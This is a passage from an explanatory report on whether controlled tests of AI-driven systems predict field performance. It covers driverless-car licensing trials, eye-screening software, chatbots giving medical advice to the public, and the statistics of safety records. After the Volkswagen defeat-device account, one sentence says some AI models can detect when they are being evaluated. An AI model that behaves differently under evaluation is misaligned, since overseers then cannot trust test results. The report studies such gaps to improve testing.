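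The second part, the Driving Intelligence Test, estimates how often the vehicle would crash by running it in a simulated Mcity where the other drivers behave like real ones. Without the test vehicle, these simulated drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. To avoid simulating huge numbers of uneventful miles, the software makes the other drivers do dangerous things more often than real people do. It then gives each crash less weight, according to how rare its causes are in ordinary traffic. After about 3,500 laps, Liu and colleagues estimated that Autoware would crash once every 332 miles, about 1,000 times as often as the average human driver.

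The laps also revealed faults that the 14 scenarios had missed. If another car edged into a small roundabout at a particular moment, Autoware replanned its path and then got stuck. Its developers fixed the error after hearing of it. Autoware also stopped at a green light to let a car pass from the side, because it didn't account for that car's red light when predicting its movement.

On the physical track, the team tested a Tesla running version 12.5.5 of its Full Self-Driving software, using a dummy car and a dummy child on low platforms that a vehicle can drive over. The Tesla passed all ten cases, five with the car turning across its path and five with the child crossing outside a crosswalk. The researchers meant these runs to show that their method works on a commercial car, and ten cases at about 20 miles per hour are weak evidence of the Tesla's safety. More significantly, Liu and McGuire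 state that they have put a range of commercial systems through the licensing test and found several deficiencies that required software changes.

### Munich and Berlin

German organisers held examinations in real traffic in 2025, when the Technical University of Munich (TUM), the inspection company DEKRA and the motor show IAA MOBILITY ran the Autonomous Driver Licence. TUM's *Autonomous Driver Licence* (2025) opened the event to companies and research teams with systems ranging from driver assistance to full automation within a limited area. The route included city streets, a motorway and roundabouts. DEKRA scheduled test sessions for July and early August, before public rides in September. IAA MOBILITY's *Experience as a Key Element* (2025) announced that a DEKRA driving instructor would decide which systems passed a standardised driving test.

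In TUM's *The ultimate challenge for autonomous driving*, the organisers offered participants a symbolic licence as "a strong message for your communication work". Every vehicle already needed permission to use the road with a safety driver. The organisers also gave entrants a detailed map of the route and recordings from sensors that had travelled it. Human learners practise near their test centre too, but they pass on the understanding that they can drive elsewhere. A car that drives well on a street mapped in advance may do worse on an unmapped one.

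The Berlin trial of June 2026 was closer to an official procedure. In Germany, a driverless vehicle needs type approval for the model and then permission to operate in a particular area. Experts assess a drive in real traffic as part of the second step. An earlier simulation of the procedure had left out the drive because it had no vehicle, so TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's TÜV inspection companies, organised one. TÜV-Verband's *Simulationsprojekt Überprüfung einer Realfahrt im Rahmen der Betriebsbereichsgenehmigung* (2026) describes the plan. TUM acted as the applicant with its research car EDGAR, and Berlin's transport department took part as the authority that would decide a real application. Markus Lienkamp, one of Pfotenhauer's co-authors, heads the TUM institute behind the car.

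EDGAR's team had a week in April to map the route from the federal transport ministry to an events venue. The car then completed the route three times, and three TÜV teams rode along and judged its driving independently. They used measuring equipment and a new scoring method, which TÜV-Verband was still working out in the weeks before the drive, to assess driving tasks taken from guidelines in the ministry's official gazette. The trade magazine All About Industries reports that the organisers called the preliminary results positive and concluded that EDGAR had driven safely and reliably within the tested area, that the test concept was practical and that adding the equipment to inspections would take only reasonable effort.

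The published conclusions include no marks, no pass threshold and no measure of how often the three teams agreed. Agreement matters because a licence should not depend on which inspector is in the car, and the trial's design was well suited to measuring it. TÜV-Verband also has an interest in the outcome, since its members sell inspections. It entered the trial in the German parliament's lobbying register in connection with the review of the approval rules (Lobbyregister, *Evaluierung der AFGBV*, 2026).

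EDGAR was also a long way from driverless approval. German rules require technical supervision, meaning someone must be able to monitor the vehicle and intervene when necessary. EDGAR had only a safety driver on board, so TÜV-Verband excluded supervision from the test. The trial therefore tested the car's driving but not how a remote supervisor would cope when the car needed help.

Dirk Stenkamp, TÜV-Verband's president, said that traffic lights and signals vary between cities, so inspectors must test a system in the area where it will work. This makes the advance mapping less unfair, because a robotaxi company would map its area anyway. The machine would also need a new examination in each city, whereas a person from Munich can drive in Berlin without one.

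TÜV-Verband also wants inspectors to have access to a vehicle's safety data, while Mcity treats the vehicle as a black box and attaches only a positioning device. Mcity's approach protects trade secrets and lets an outsider test any car. But an examiner who sees a car stop in front of a child cannot tell from outside whether it recognised the child or braked for the parked van beside her.

### How to mark a machine

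In the British driving test, the examiner sorts mistakes into driving faults, serious faults and dangerous faults. A candidate passes with up to 15 driving faults but fails with a single serious or dangerous one. The examiner must judge whether a late signal was just untidy or could have caused an accident. *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (2024) observes that examiners test people on only a limited number of road rules and assess their compliance qualitatively. After the test, the state checks on drivers only occasionally, for example with speed cameras.

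The paper proposes a numerical alternative for machines. It draws the behaviours expected of a good driver from the British Highway Code and European approval rules, then tests each one in varied simulated scenarios. It scores each behaviour in each scenario by measuring what the vehicle detected, how it responded and the path it took, and it sets the pass thresholds from data on the best driving. The title's phrase "careful and competent" is also the British legal standard for driverless vehicles. Numerical scores would let two laboratories reach the same verdict, but someone still has to decide what counts as the best driving when, say, a cyclist wobbles and a lorry is close behind.

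Mcity's licensing test is simpler to score because it counts only collisions, so an overly cautious vehicle could do well in it. TÜV Nord's *Are things finally on the move* describes the driverless buses that began running in Bad Birnbach, Bavaria, in 2017. They travelled at 15 km/h, and when a vehicle stopped in front of one, a safety driver had to steer around it. A British examiner would mark a learner down for such hesitation because it holds up traffic and tempts other drivers into risky overtaking.

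The RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, would use a driving examiner's skill as the benchmark for machines. This is justifiably higher than the standard for learners. Society accepts that new drivers are worse than average because they soon improve and each drives only one car. A software release does not change until the next update, and a company can install it in thousands of cars overnight.

### What a short test leaves out

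Even a perfect marking scheme applies only to the situations in the test. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) explains why such a short test is enough for people. A driving test barely touches on common sense or the ability to handle unfamiliar situations. Licensing covers these indirectly through a minimum age, supervised lessons and a brief look by a human examiner, and mandatory insurance is a further safeguard. A 12-year-old who drives very well still can't get a licence. Koopman and Wagner find that no test alone can give the assurance about a machine that the age limit gives about a person.

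The arithmetic shows how much of the work the other conditions are doing. Suppose that a system fails dangerously in 1 of every 1,000 situations it meets, and that its examination consists of 50 situations drawn at random. Its chance of passing is

(1 − 1/1,000)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95

so it passes about 95% of the time. If 1,000 cars with this system each meet 100 situations a day, they will fail dangerously about 100 times a day.

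Suppose that, before the test, the examiner thinks the car is equally likely to have this fault or to be sound. A sound car always passes and a faulty one passes 95% of the time, so a pass raises the examiner's confidence that the car is sound from 50% to only about 51%. The same calculation applies to a learner with a rare but dangerous habit. Examiners can accept such weak evidence about a learner because they know from decades of records roughly how safely people drive after passing.

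An examiner can't assume that abilities that go together in people also go together in machines. A person who stops for a pedestrian at a crosswalk will nearly always stop for one a little further along the street, so an examiner needs to see only the first. Autoware passed every case with a pedestrian at a crosswalk but failed most of the pedestrian cases where there was no crosswalk. In one failure, the pedestrian was 14.7 metres away at the start and the researchers rated the risk as low, but Autoware braked late and never hard enough.

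A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 shows how strange such gaps can be. *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Bauranov, 2026) describes how a hit-and-run driver threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked but ran her over. Its software did not detect that she was trapped underneath, so the car began to pull over and dragged her 20 feet. Eight months later, a Waymo car hit a metal barrier that hooked onto it, then scraped five parked vehicles before stopping. In federal records, Bauranov found other robotaxis that kept moving after hitting cyclists, pedestrians or pets. Human drivers also fail to stop after crashes, as the hit-and-run driver did, but examiners do not need to test whether a learner would think to look under the car.

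Mcity's examination would probably have missed this fault too. Its 14 scenarios represent 71.5% of crashes on ordinary urban roads, where people do nearly all the driving, so they mainly reflect how human drivers crash. The simulated laps are more open-ended, but each lap ends when the test vehicle crashes, and the Cruise car made its worst mistake after its crash.

### Longer tests and narrower licences

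Examiners could lengthen the examination, which is easier with a machine because it doesn't get tired. But if a system fails in 1 of 1,000 situations, they would have to test it in 2,995 random ones to have a 95% chance of seeing it fail. With 723 situations, the number of cases in Mcity's test of Autoware, it would still pass about 49% of the time. Examiners can use fewer situations if they concentrate on dangerous ones. If they make the ones that trigger the fault 20 times as common, 149 situations are enough for the same 95% chance, but they have to know roughly which situations those are.

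The list of known faults to test for can at least grow. Bauranov proposes that when one company's vehicles fail dangerously, the federal regulator should be able to make every other company test for the same fault and prove that it has corrected any problem. After the Cruise crash, for example, each operator would have had to show what its cars do when a person is underneath. A simulator can rerun every old test on each new version of the software, whereas a human driving test would become unbearably long if it kept expanding this way.

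Examiners can also limit a licence to the conditions the test covered. Sivak and Schoettle rejected graduated licences based on experience but accepted provisional ones based on conditions. A car that had not been shown to handle snow or darkness would get a licence that excluded both, and could take a wider test after an upgrade. South Korea's approval of Hyundai's MobED Pro already works in much the same way.

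Such limits work best when the machine can detect that it has reached one. Darkness and the edge of a map are easy to detect. But a car may not detect that it is leaving its operational design domain when it encounters something its developers never foresaw, which Koopman and Wagner count as an unsolved problem. A person with a daytime licence who comes upon a flooded road can tell that something is wrong even if the licence doesn't mention floods.

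Koopman and Wagner would keep the driving test. They consider a trial in real operation essential for confirming that simulation and analysis are right, and would combine it with rigorous engineering, close monitoring after deployment and a staff culture that takes safety seriously. Liu also acknowledges that no test could prevent every crash. In this combined role, an examination is more useful for rejecting machines than for approving them. One pass hardly changed the imaginary examiner's opinion, but Autoware's failures were enough to show that it should not carry passengers in a city.

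A test that works mainly by rejecting bad candidates has to be compulsory, because a developer that expects to fail can skip a voluntary one. In 2024 Liu asked for a federal regulation, "or perhaps a voluntary test", and said that companies ready for large-scale deployment should find the test easy. In 2025 he and McGuire described manufacturers passing the tests and then certifying themselves. In February 2026 he asked Congress to fund research towards a national safety framework, and told lawmakers that a dedicated programme "would not regulate technology", according to Mcity (2026). Research funding would improve the examination without obliging any company to take it.

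## Does success in a controlled test carry over to the field?

Even a compulsory test shows only how a system behaves under test conditions. To find out whether the result holds in the field, researchers have to measure the same system in both settings. Some of the best evidence of this kind comes from medicine, where researchers have studied programs that read photographs of the eye, first in the laboratory and then in ordinary clinics.

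### Eye screening in the laboratory and the clinic

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina. It can cause blindness, but early treatment reduces the risk. A screening program uses photographs of the retina to identify who needs to see an eye specialist. Researchers score the program by its sensitivity (the share of diseased cases it detects) and its specificity (the share of healthy cases it clears). They should also report how many photographs the program could not use, but many do not.

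Google's system did very well on stored photographs. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019) tested it on images of 7,517 patients from Thailand's national screening programme. Its sensitivity was 96.8% and its specificity 95.6%, while the programme's own graders scored 73.4% and 98.0%. These figures exclude 4,595 of 29,943 images that the system, the grader or both rejected as unusable, and the researchers concede that this may have inflated the system's score. The marking may also have inflated it, because specialists reviewed only a small sample of the images on which system and grader agreed. When the researchers adjusted for the estimated number of errors the two had shared, the system's sensitivity fell to 86.2% and the graders' to 61.1%.

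Google then installed the system in 11 Thai clinics. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed the nurses who used it. MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reports that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to refuse poor ones, but nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. A patient whose image was rejected had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse could see no sign of disease. Slow internet connections also delayed results, and one nurse described screening only ten patients in two hours. The system already had European clearance for medical devices (the CE mark), which focused on accuracy.

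Beede and colleagues were studying how people worked with the system, so they did not measure its accuracy in those clinics. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, measured it at nine Thai primary care sites, where specialists checked every image as a safeguard. Among 7,651 patients, the system had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4% for sight-threatening disease, while the specialists' sensitivity was 84.8%. The system still read good photographs accurately in the field, and the difficulty was mostly in obtaining them.

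IDx-DR, a rival system, was tested in clinics before its approval in the United States. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The clinics' own staff took the photographs after four hours of training, and the developers froze the software before the trial began. Expert photographers also took wider images of each patient, and a specialist reading centre graded these to provide the reference standard. IDx-DR had to exceed 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. It scored 87.2% and 90.7%, and gave a result for 96.1% of the patients whose images the reading centre could grade. It then became the first diagnostic AI in any field of medicine that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to work without a clinician reading the image.

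In the laboratory, an almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97%. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to less skilled photographers, a less selective sample of patients and a stricter reference standard, in which the expert images covered more than twice as much of the retina. The lower figure is more useful to a regulator because it was measured with the kind of staff who would use the system. However, its 95% confidence interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be below the pass mark. The lead author also ran the company that made the system.

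Since these trials, other studies have examined both systems in routine use. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, sampled 4,537 patients from about 600,000 whom Google's system had screened. Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, tested IDx-DR at a German diabetes centre where staff did not use drops to widen patients' pupils, though 23.6% of patients in the American trial had needed them. Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues (2026), in *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, tested a third product, RetinaLyze, in ten Danish practices.

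The studies in the table used different thresholds for disease, from any retinopathy in Denmark to severe retinopathy in India, so the table can't be used to rank the products.

| Study | System and setting | Patients | Sensitivity | Specificity | Unusable images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, 2019 | Google, stored Thai images | 7,517 | 96.8% | 95.6% | 15%, left out of the scores |
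| Beede and colleagues, 2020 | Google, 11 Thai clinics | Not applicable | Not measured | Not measured | More than 20% |
| Raumviboonsuk and colleagues, 2022 | Google, nine Thai clinics | 7,651 | 91.4% | 95.4% | Included among the 31.5% of patients referred |
| Brant and colleagues, 2025 | Google, 45 Indian sites | 4,537 | 97.0% | 96.4% | 20.9% |
| Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018 | IDx-DR, ten American clinics | 900 | 87.2% | 90.7% | 3.9% |
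| Poschkamp and colleagues, 2025 | IDx-DR, German centre, no drops | 1,716 | 90.2% | 83.0% | 25.5%, and another 7.8% lacked the required images |
| Krogh and colleagues, 2026 | RetinaLyze, ten Danish practices | 183 | 73.7% | 90.2% | None according to the software, 18.6% according to reviewers |

The German result depends heavily on how one counts patients without a usable image. Of 313 patients with more than mild disease, IDx-DR detected 165, missed 18 and gave no result for 130. Its sensitivity is 90.2% if the 130 are excluded and 52.7% if they count as missed. If the clinic sends everyone without a result to an ophthalmologist, 295 of the 313, or about 94%, are referred. The clinic would then refer 900 of its 1,716 patients in total, so the software would save a little under half of the specialist examinations. That may be acceptable at a centre with eye doctors nearby, but it is less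 acceptable in rural Thailand.

Accepting bad images can be dangerous, which is a more serious problem than the inconvenience of rejecting too many. The Danish software flagged no images as poor, although reviewers found 68 that nobody could grade. When Krogh and colleagues removed the poor images, sensitivity rose from 73.7% to 80.0%. Only 19 of the images they analysed came from eyes with disease, so the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

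The accuracy of deep learning systems that detect diabetic retinopathy seems to carry over fairly well to real clinics. *Real-World Prospective Validation and Economic Evaluation of Deep Learning-based Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (Ran, Ding and colleagues, 2025) pooled 47 studies that tested these systems on new patients in real settings. For disease serious enough to refer, a system had about a 96% chance of ranking a random diseased case above a random healthy one. Results differed significantly depending on whether clinics widened pupils and how they controlled image quality. Published averages may also overstate the systems' accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites a review of research in poorer countries in which about 31 studies excluded unusable images from their results.

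### Chatbots and the people who consult them

The eye programs lost a little accuracy in the clinic, but the language models in an Oxford-led experiment did far worse once members of the public used them. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked doctors to write ten scenarios in which a person falls ill at home. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any method they liked. Most of the control group searched the web or went to sites they trusted.

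Working alone from the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right action 56.3% of the time, while people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

The transcripts show that information was lost both when users described their symptoms and when they chose among the models' suggestions. A relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model, which was less often than when the models had the full text. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the user's first message left out important symptoms. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only about a third of them correct, and users were poor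 at picking the right ones. Two users described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The usual tests did not predict this result. Bean and colleagues chose questions in the style of medical licensing exams that matched their scenarios. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. If a health service had relied on the exam scores to approve the model, it would have approved a product that was no better for patients than a web search.

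The participants were not ill, and real fear or pain might have made them more or less careful. The experiment also ran from August to October 2024, and today's models are much more capable, so its percentages do not describe current products. A newer model may ask better questions and so draw out symptoms that users leave out. Another exam taken by the model alone can't show whether it does, which is why Bean and colleagues want developers to test with real users before deployment.

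### Why results change

The simplest reason test results can fail to carry over is that the inputs differ. The stored Thai images and the clinics differed in lighting, cameras and patients. In India, Google's system rejected 32.5% of images from people over 60 and 14.9% from younger people. Testing on a laboratory collection with few older patients would have hidden much of this problem.

A change in the mix of patients can also make a result less useful without making the machine any less accurate. The American trial deliberately recruited extra high-risk patients, and about 24% of those it analysed had the disease. At IDx-DR's sensitivity and specificity, about 75% of the patients it flags in such a group really have it. If only 5% of patients have the disease, the figure is

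(0.872 × 0.05) / (0.872 × 0.05 + 0.093 × 0.95) ≈ 0.33

so two of every three referrals are false alarms. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* reports an extreme case. The software, DAIRET, caught all 25 patients with disease that needed referral, but it flagged 271 people to do so.

Robots have similar trouble with unfamiliar inputs. Kolhar describes robots that learn by imitating recorded human demonstrations and then struggle when the floor has a different texture or an object lies at an unfamiliar angle. He calls this weakness well documented but gives no success rates for the same robot in a laboratory and in a home or factory, so his account supports the claim that performance drops but doesn't show by how much. He recommends that testers deliberately go beyond the conditions in the training data. Farrell and colleagues describe a related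 gap with a spacecraft arm, which seemed to meet some requirements in simulation until the researchers tried the physical hardware.

An operator can sometimes make field conditions more like test conditions. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team sealed the windows of examination rooms in two Indian health centres and had patients sit in the dark for at least two minutes so that their pupils widened naturally. At the centre where the team later deployed the software, human graders could use about 93% of the images. A factory can do the same for a robot by keeping the lighting constant and marking where parts go, but a city can't control road conditions this way for a car.

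Laboratory testers also usually know what the system needs from them, but ordinary users may not. Bean's participants had to guess which symptoms to mention. Practice can help. At the Indian health centre, agreement between the software and the human graders on image quality rose from no better than chance to a substantial level in under five months, which Duggal and colleagues attribute to better photographs. A test confined to the first weeks would have underrated the system, but a test run only with experts would have missed how poorly it worked at first.

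In the field, a machine also meets other agents that respond to what it does. Bean and colleagues tried replacing their human participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did, and their scores did not predict which scenarios people would find hard. They were also too consistent, with all ten choosing the right action or all ten choosing a wrong one in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario. Simulated participants are useful only if someone has checked their behaviour against that of real people. On the pavement, the other agents may be copies of the same machine. An examiner who tests delivery robots one at a time will not see several change route at once and block the way, as Coco's did in Chicago.

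Many real tasks are longer than the test. Suppose a robot completes each step of a job correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent. It will get through a ten-step demonstration without a mistake about 90% of the time, but through a 200-step shift only about 13% of the time. A robot that notices and corrects its mistakes will do much better, so testers should watch what happens after an error instead of resetting the robot each time.

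Reading the photograph is only one part of saving a patient's sight. Duggal and colleagues tried to telephone the 64 referred patients and reached 28. Nine had followed the advice, but five of them had gone to places with no eye care. The most common reason for not going was the harvest. More sensitive software would not have helped those patients.

Developers optimise for the test, often without meaning to cheat. Poschkamp and colleagues adjusted the referral threshold of another eye program, RetCAD, which raised its sensitivity from 70.4% to 93.6% but lowered its specificity from 93.9% to 69.1%. They chose the threshold using the same patients they tested it on, so the program will probably do somewhat worse on new patients. Researchers can guard against this by keeping test material away from developers. Bean and colleagues wrote new scenarios because a model might have learned existing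 ones during training.

### The cars that recognised their test

Volkswagen sold cars that behaved differently when they were being tested. In a laboratory emissions test, the car stays in place with its driven wheels on rollers while a driver follows a published sequence of speeds and equipment analyses the exhaust. Using the same sequence for every car lets regulators compare models, but it also makes the test easy to recognise.

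In spring 2013, researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable emissions analysers to three diesel cars and drove them on American roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation had commissioned the work, expecting to show that diesels sold in the United States were clean. In a California regulator's laboratory, a Volkswagen Jetta and a Volkswagen Passat both met the limit for nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs and contribute to smog. On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road.

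After the results appeared in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and in December it recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found that they still emitted too much on the road. The regulator and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until the company explained the difference between test and road emissions. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had installed a "defeat device", software that detected the test.

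The software checked for test conditions using signals such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. If the signals matched a test, the car ran its exhaust treatment fully. Otherwise it cut the treatment back, and emissions rose to as much as 40 times the limit, according to the EPA. Full treatment would have worn out parts sooner and, in some models, used more of a cleaning fluid, which owners would have had to refill more often. When some cars developed faults, Volkswagen's engineers suspected that the software was leaving them in test mode on ordinary roads. They added the steering wheel's angle as an extra signal to help the software distinguish tests from normal driving.

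Volkswagen sold about 11 million cars worldwide with software that detected emissions tests and switched the car into a test mode. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States and agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. The laboratory's instruments had correctly measured the emissions of a car in test mode. Some AI models can also detect when someone is evaluating them, even though no engineer wrote a rule for it.

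The European Union responded by requiring new car models, from September 2017, to pass a "real driving emissions" test on the road as well as the laboratory test. The car carries a portable analyser through ordinary traffic for 90 to 120 minutes, covering roughly equal distances in town, on rural roads and on motorways. Traffic, hills and weather make every trip different, and the driver steers normally, so software can't detect the test by looking for a fixed sequence of speeds or a still steering wheel.

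Road tests are more realistic than laboratory tests but less precise, because portable analysers have larger errors and two trips by the same car give different results. European law therefore let new diesel models emit 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre on the road, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams. It cut the multiple to 1.43 from 2020 and later to 1.1. Part of the first allowance was there to give carmakers time to improve their engines. The rules also limit the test to certain temperatures and altitudes, so a maker could still build a car that is clean only under those conditions. Tests of cars that customers already own make this riskier for the maker, because it does not choose which car is tested.

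### What a controlled test is still good for

Europe kept its laboratory test because a controlled test does some things better than a road test, such as rejecting systems that are plainly unfit. Before deployment, Duggal and colleagues ran three commercial programs for detecting eye disease on images from 250 patients. One program found disease in 89% of the eyes, while the expert grader found it in 27%. Its specificity was about 14%, so a clinic that used it would have sent nearly everyone to a specialist. Another program, which the FDA had approved, was withdrawn after an early analysis showed low specificity. Local tests like these are a small burden compared with the harm of putting a bad system into a clinic.

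Controlled tests also allow fair comparisons. Duggal's team could rank the programs because all of them read the same images. In routine use, each program would have read images of different patients taken by different photographers, and either difference could have affected the scores. A comparison also exposed the Volkswagen fraud, because the road figures would not have looked so suspicious without the laboratory figures.

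Some situations are too dangerous to stage in public. Mcity could send a dummy child into the path of a moving Tesla on a closed track. Pilots can practise a sensor failure in a simulator, although Boeing's sessions for the 737 MAX left out the critical failure. Bean and colleagues used written scenarios for the same reason and recommend more realistic trials only after models succeed in these scenarios. Researchers can study what happens when a chatbot tells an imaginary patient with a bleed around the brain to lie down in a dark room, but they could not ethically wait to see whether a real patient followed that advice.

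## How much safe operation is enough to prove safety?

An operating record comes from real use, so it avoids the problem of imitating real conditions. But because serious harm is rare, a machine with a clean record may be safe or may not have run long enough to hurt anyone.

### Counting miles without a death

Suppose that a fleet of driverless cars has fatal accidents at an average rate of r per mile, and that the risk on each mile doesn't depend on what happened before. The chance that the fleet drives n miles without a death is

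e^(−rn)

This chance falls to 5% when rn equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. A fleet therefore needs about 3/r miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is below r. Bauranov puts the American traffic death rate in 2025 at 1.1 per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 272 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no worse.

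A single death raises the requirement to about 4.7/r, or 430 million miles, and a second raises it to about 6.3/r, or 570 million.

The 95% means that a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had at least one death by then 95% of the time. The probability that the fleet is safer than people may not be 95%, because it also depends on how likely this seemed before anyone counted the miles.

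Kalra and Paddock made this calculation well known in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. They used the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and arrived at 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, Google's fleet had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously since 2009.

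The result depends heavily on which harm one counts, since injuries and minor crashes are far more common than deaths.

| Miles needed to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the rate is no higher than for people, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| What the rate is, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
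| That the rate is 20% lower than for people | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row is so much larger than the first because a fleet that is 20% safer than people will still kill some, and the numbers will vary by chance. If H is the human death rate and A is the improvement as a fraction, the fleet saves AHn lives over n miles on average. Random variation in its own death count is about √((1 − A)Hn). The saving grows in proportion to the miles but the variation grows only with their square root, so the saving eventually stands out. Kalra and Paddock's formula for the distance is equivalent to

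n = z²(1 − A) / (A²H)

where z is 2.49 if the fleet is to have an 80% chance of passing the test. Because A is squared, a small improvement is very expensive to prove. For a fleet that is 5% safer than people, the answer is 215 billion miles, which would take the 100 cars nearly 10,000 years.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety" and would also need other evidence, such as simulation and pilot studies. A simulator can gather evidence faster by making dangerous encounters more common, as Mcity's does, as long as it is realistic. Kalra and Paddock also pointed out that the human benchmark changes over time. The US traffic death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, and a car only as safe as that year's drivers would have been well below the human standard by 2013.

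RAND's arithmetic still holds, but fleets have grown. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver by March 2026, according to Quartz (2026), and 271.3 million by June. At that pace, it covers RAND's 275 million miles in well under two years, but 11 billion miles would take more than 50 years.

### One failure in a billion hours

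Aviation's target is much stricter. A critical aircraft system is usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this is reasonable given the size of a fleet. At that rate, if 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years, there is about a 10% chance that the system fails catastrophically on at least one of them, and each aircraft has many such systems.

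The 3/r rule requires three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. In the same year, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* examined a case ten times stricter, with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for a first failure to 114 years, but these systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten.

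Littlewood and Strigini took a different route to much the same answer. They imagined an observer who starts with no idea of the failure rate and then watches the system run for t₀ hours without a failure. For this observer, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After watching a system run for 1,000 hours without failure, an observer should expect even odds that it will run another 1,000 without failure, and only a one-in-ten chance that it will run another 9,000. An observer who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must first watch the system run for a billion hours without failure.

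One way to shorten testing is to run it faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system takes one input a day and a tester can check each input in a tenth of a second, the test takes about 16 months. But a flight control computer takes ten or more inputs every second and already needs most of its processing power to keep up, so this method would save almost no time.

Another approach is to keep fixing bugs and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to the failure rates of an experimental program as its first bugs were removed. The curve reached the required failure rate after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would have taken about 340,000 years of testing. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up first. The rarer ones that remain take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less.

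Engineers can also have separate teams write versions of the software and use the majority's output, so that the system fails only if most versions fail together. This would make failures much rarer if the versions failed independently. But experiments have found a much smaller gain, partly because an input that defeats one team's program tends to be hard for every team. Similarly, clean glass defeats all of the delivery robot's sensors at once.

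Regulators approve airliners on evidence about design and process instead of a statistical demonstration of safety. For road vehicles, the safety standard set by human drivers is low enough that statistics can contribute some evidence.

### Deaths in Waymo's record

By February 2026, Waymo had driven 200 million miles with two deaths, according to Bauranov, who calls this somewhat better than the rate for American drivers. Waymo's rate is 1.0 deaths per 100 million miles, against 1.1 for human drivers, but two deaths are too few to show that Waymo is safer. The 95% confidence interval for its underlying rate runs from 0.12 per 100 million miles, about a ninth of the human rate, to 3.6, more than three times the human rate.

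The comparison also divides deaths by mileage in two different ways. When two cars collide and one person dies, the national statistics count one death against the miles driven by both cars. If one of the cars is a robotaxi, its company counts one death against the robotaxi's miles alone, so a fair benchmark for a single company would be higher than 1.1. On the other hand, the national figure includes motorways and rural roads, which are very different from the city streets where Waymo operates.

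Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to draw a conclusion about deaths. It counts deaths within a larger category, crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. Its data to June 2026 imply three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, a reduction of 95%. Even allowing for chance, the true reduction is probably at least 85%. The count of three could rise, because Waymo includes a crash only if a police report confirms its severity, and sets aside cases where it could not get the report in time.

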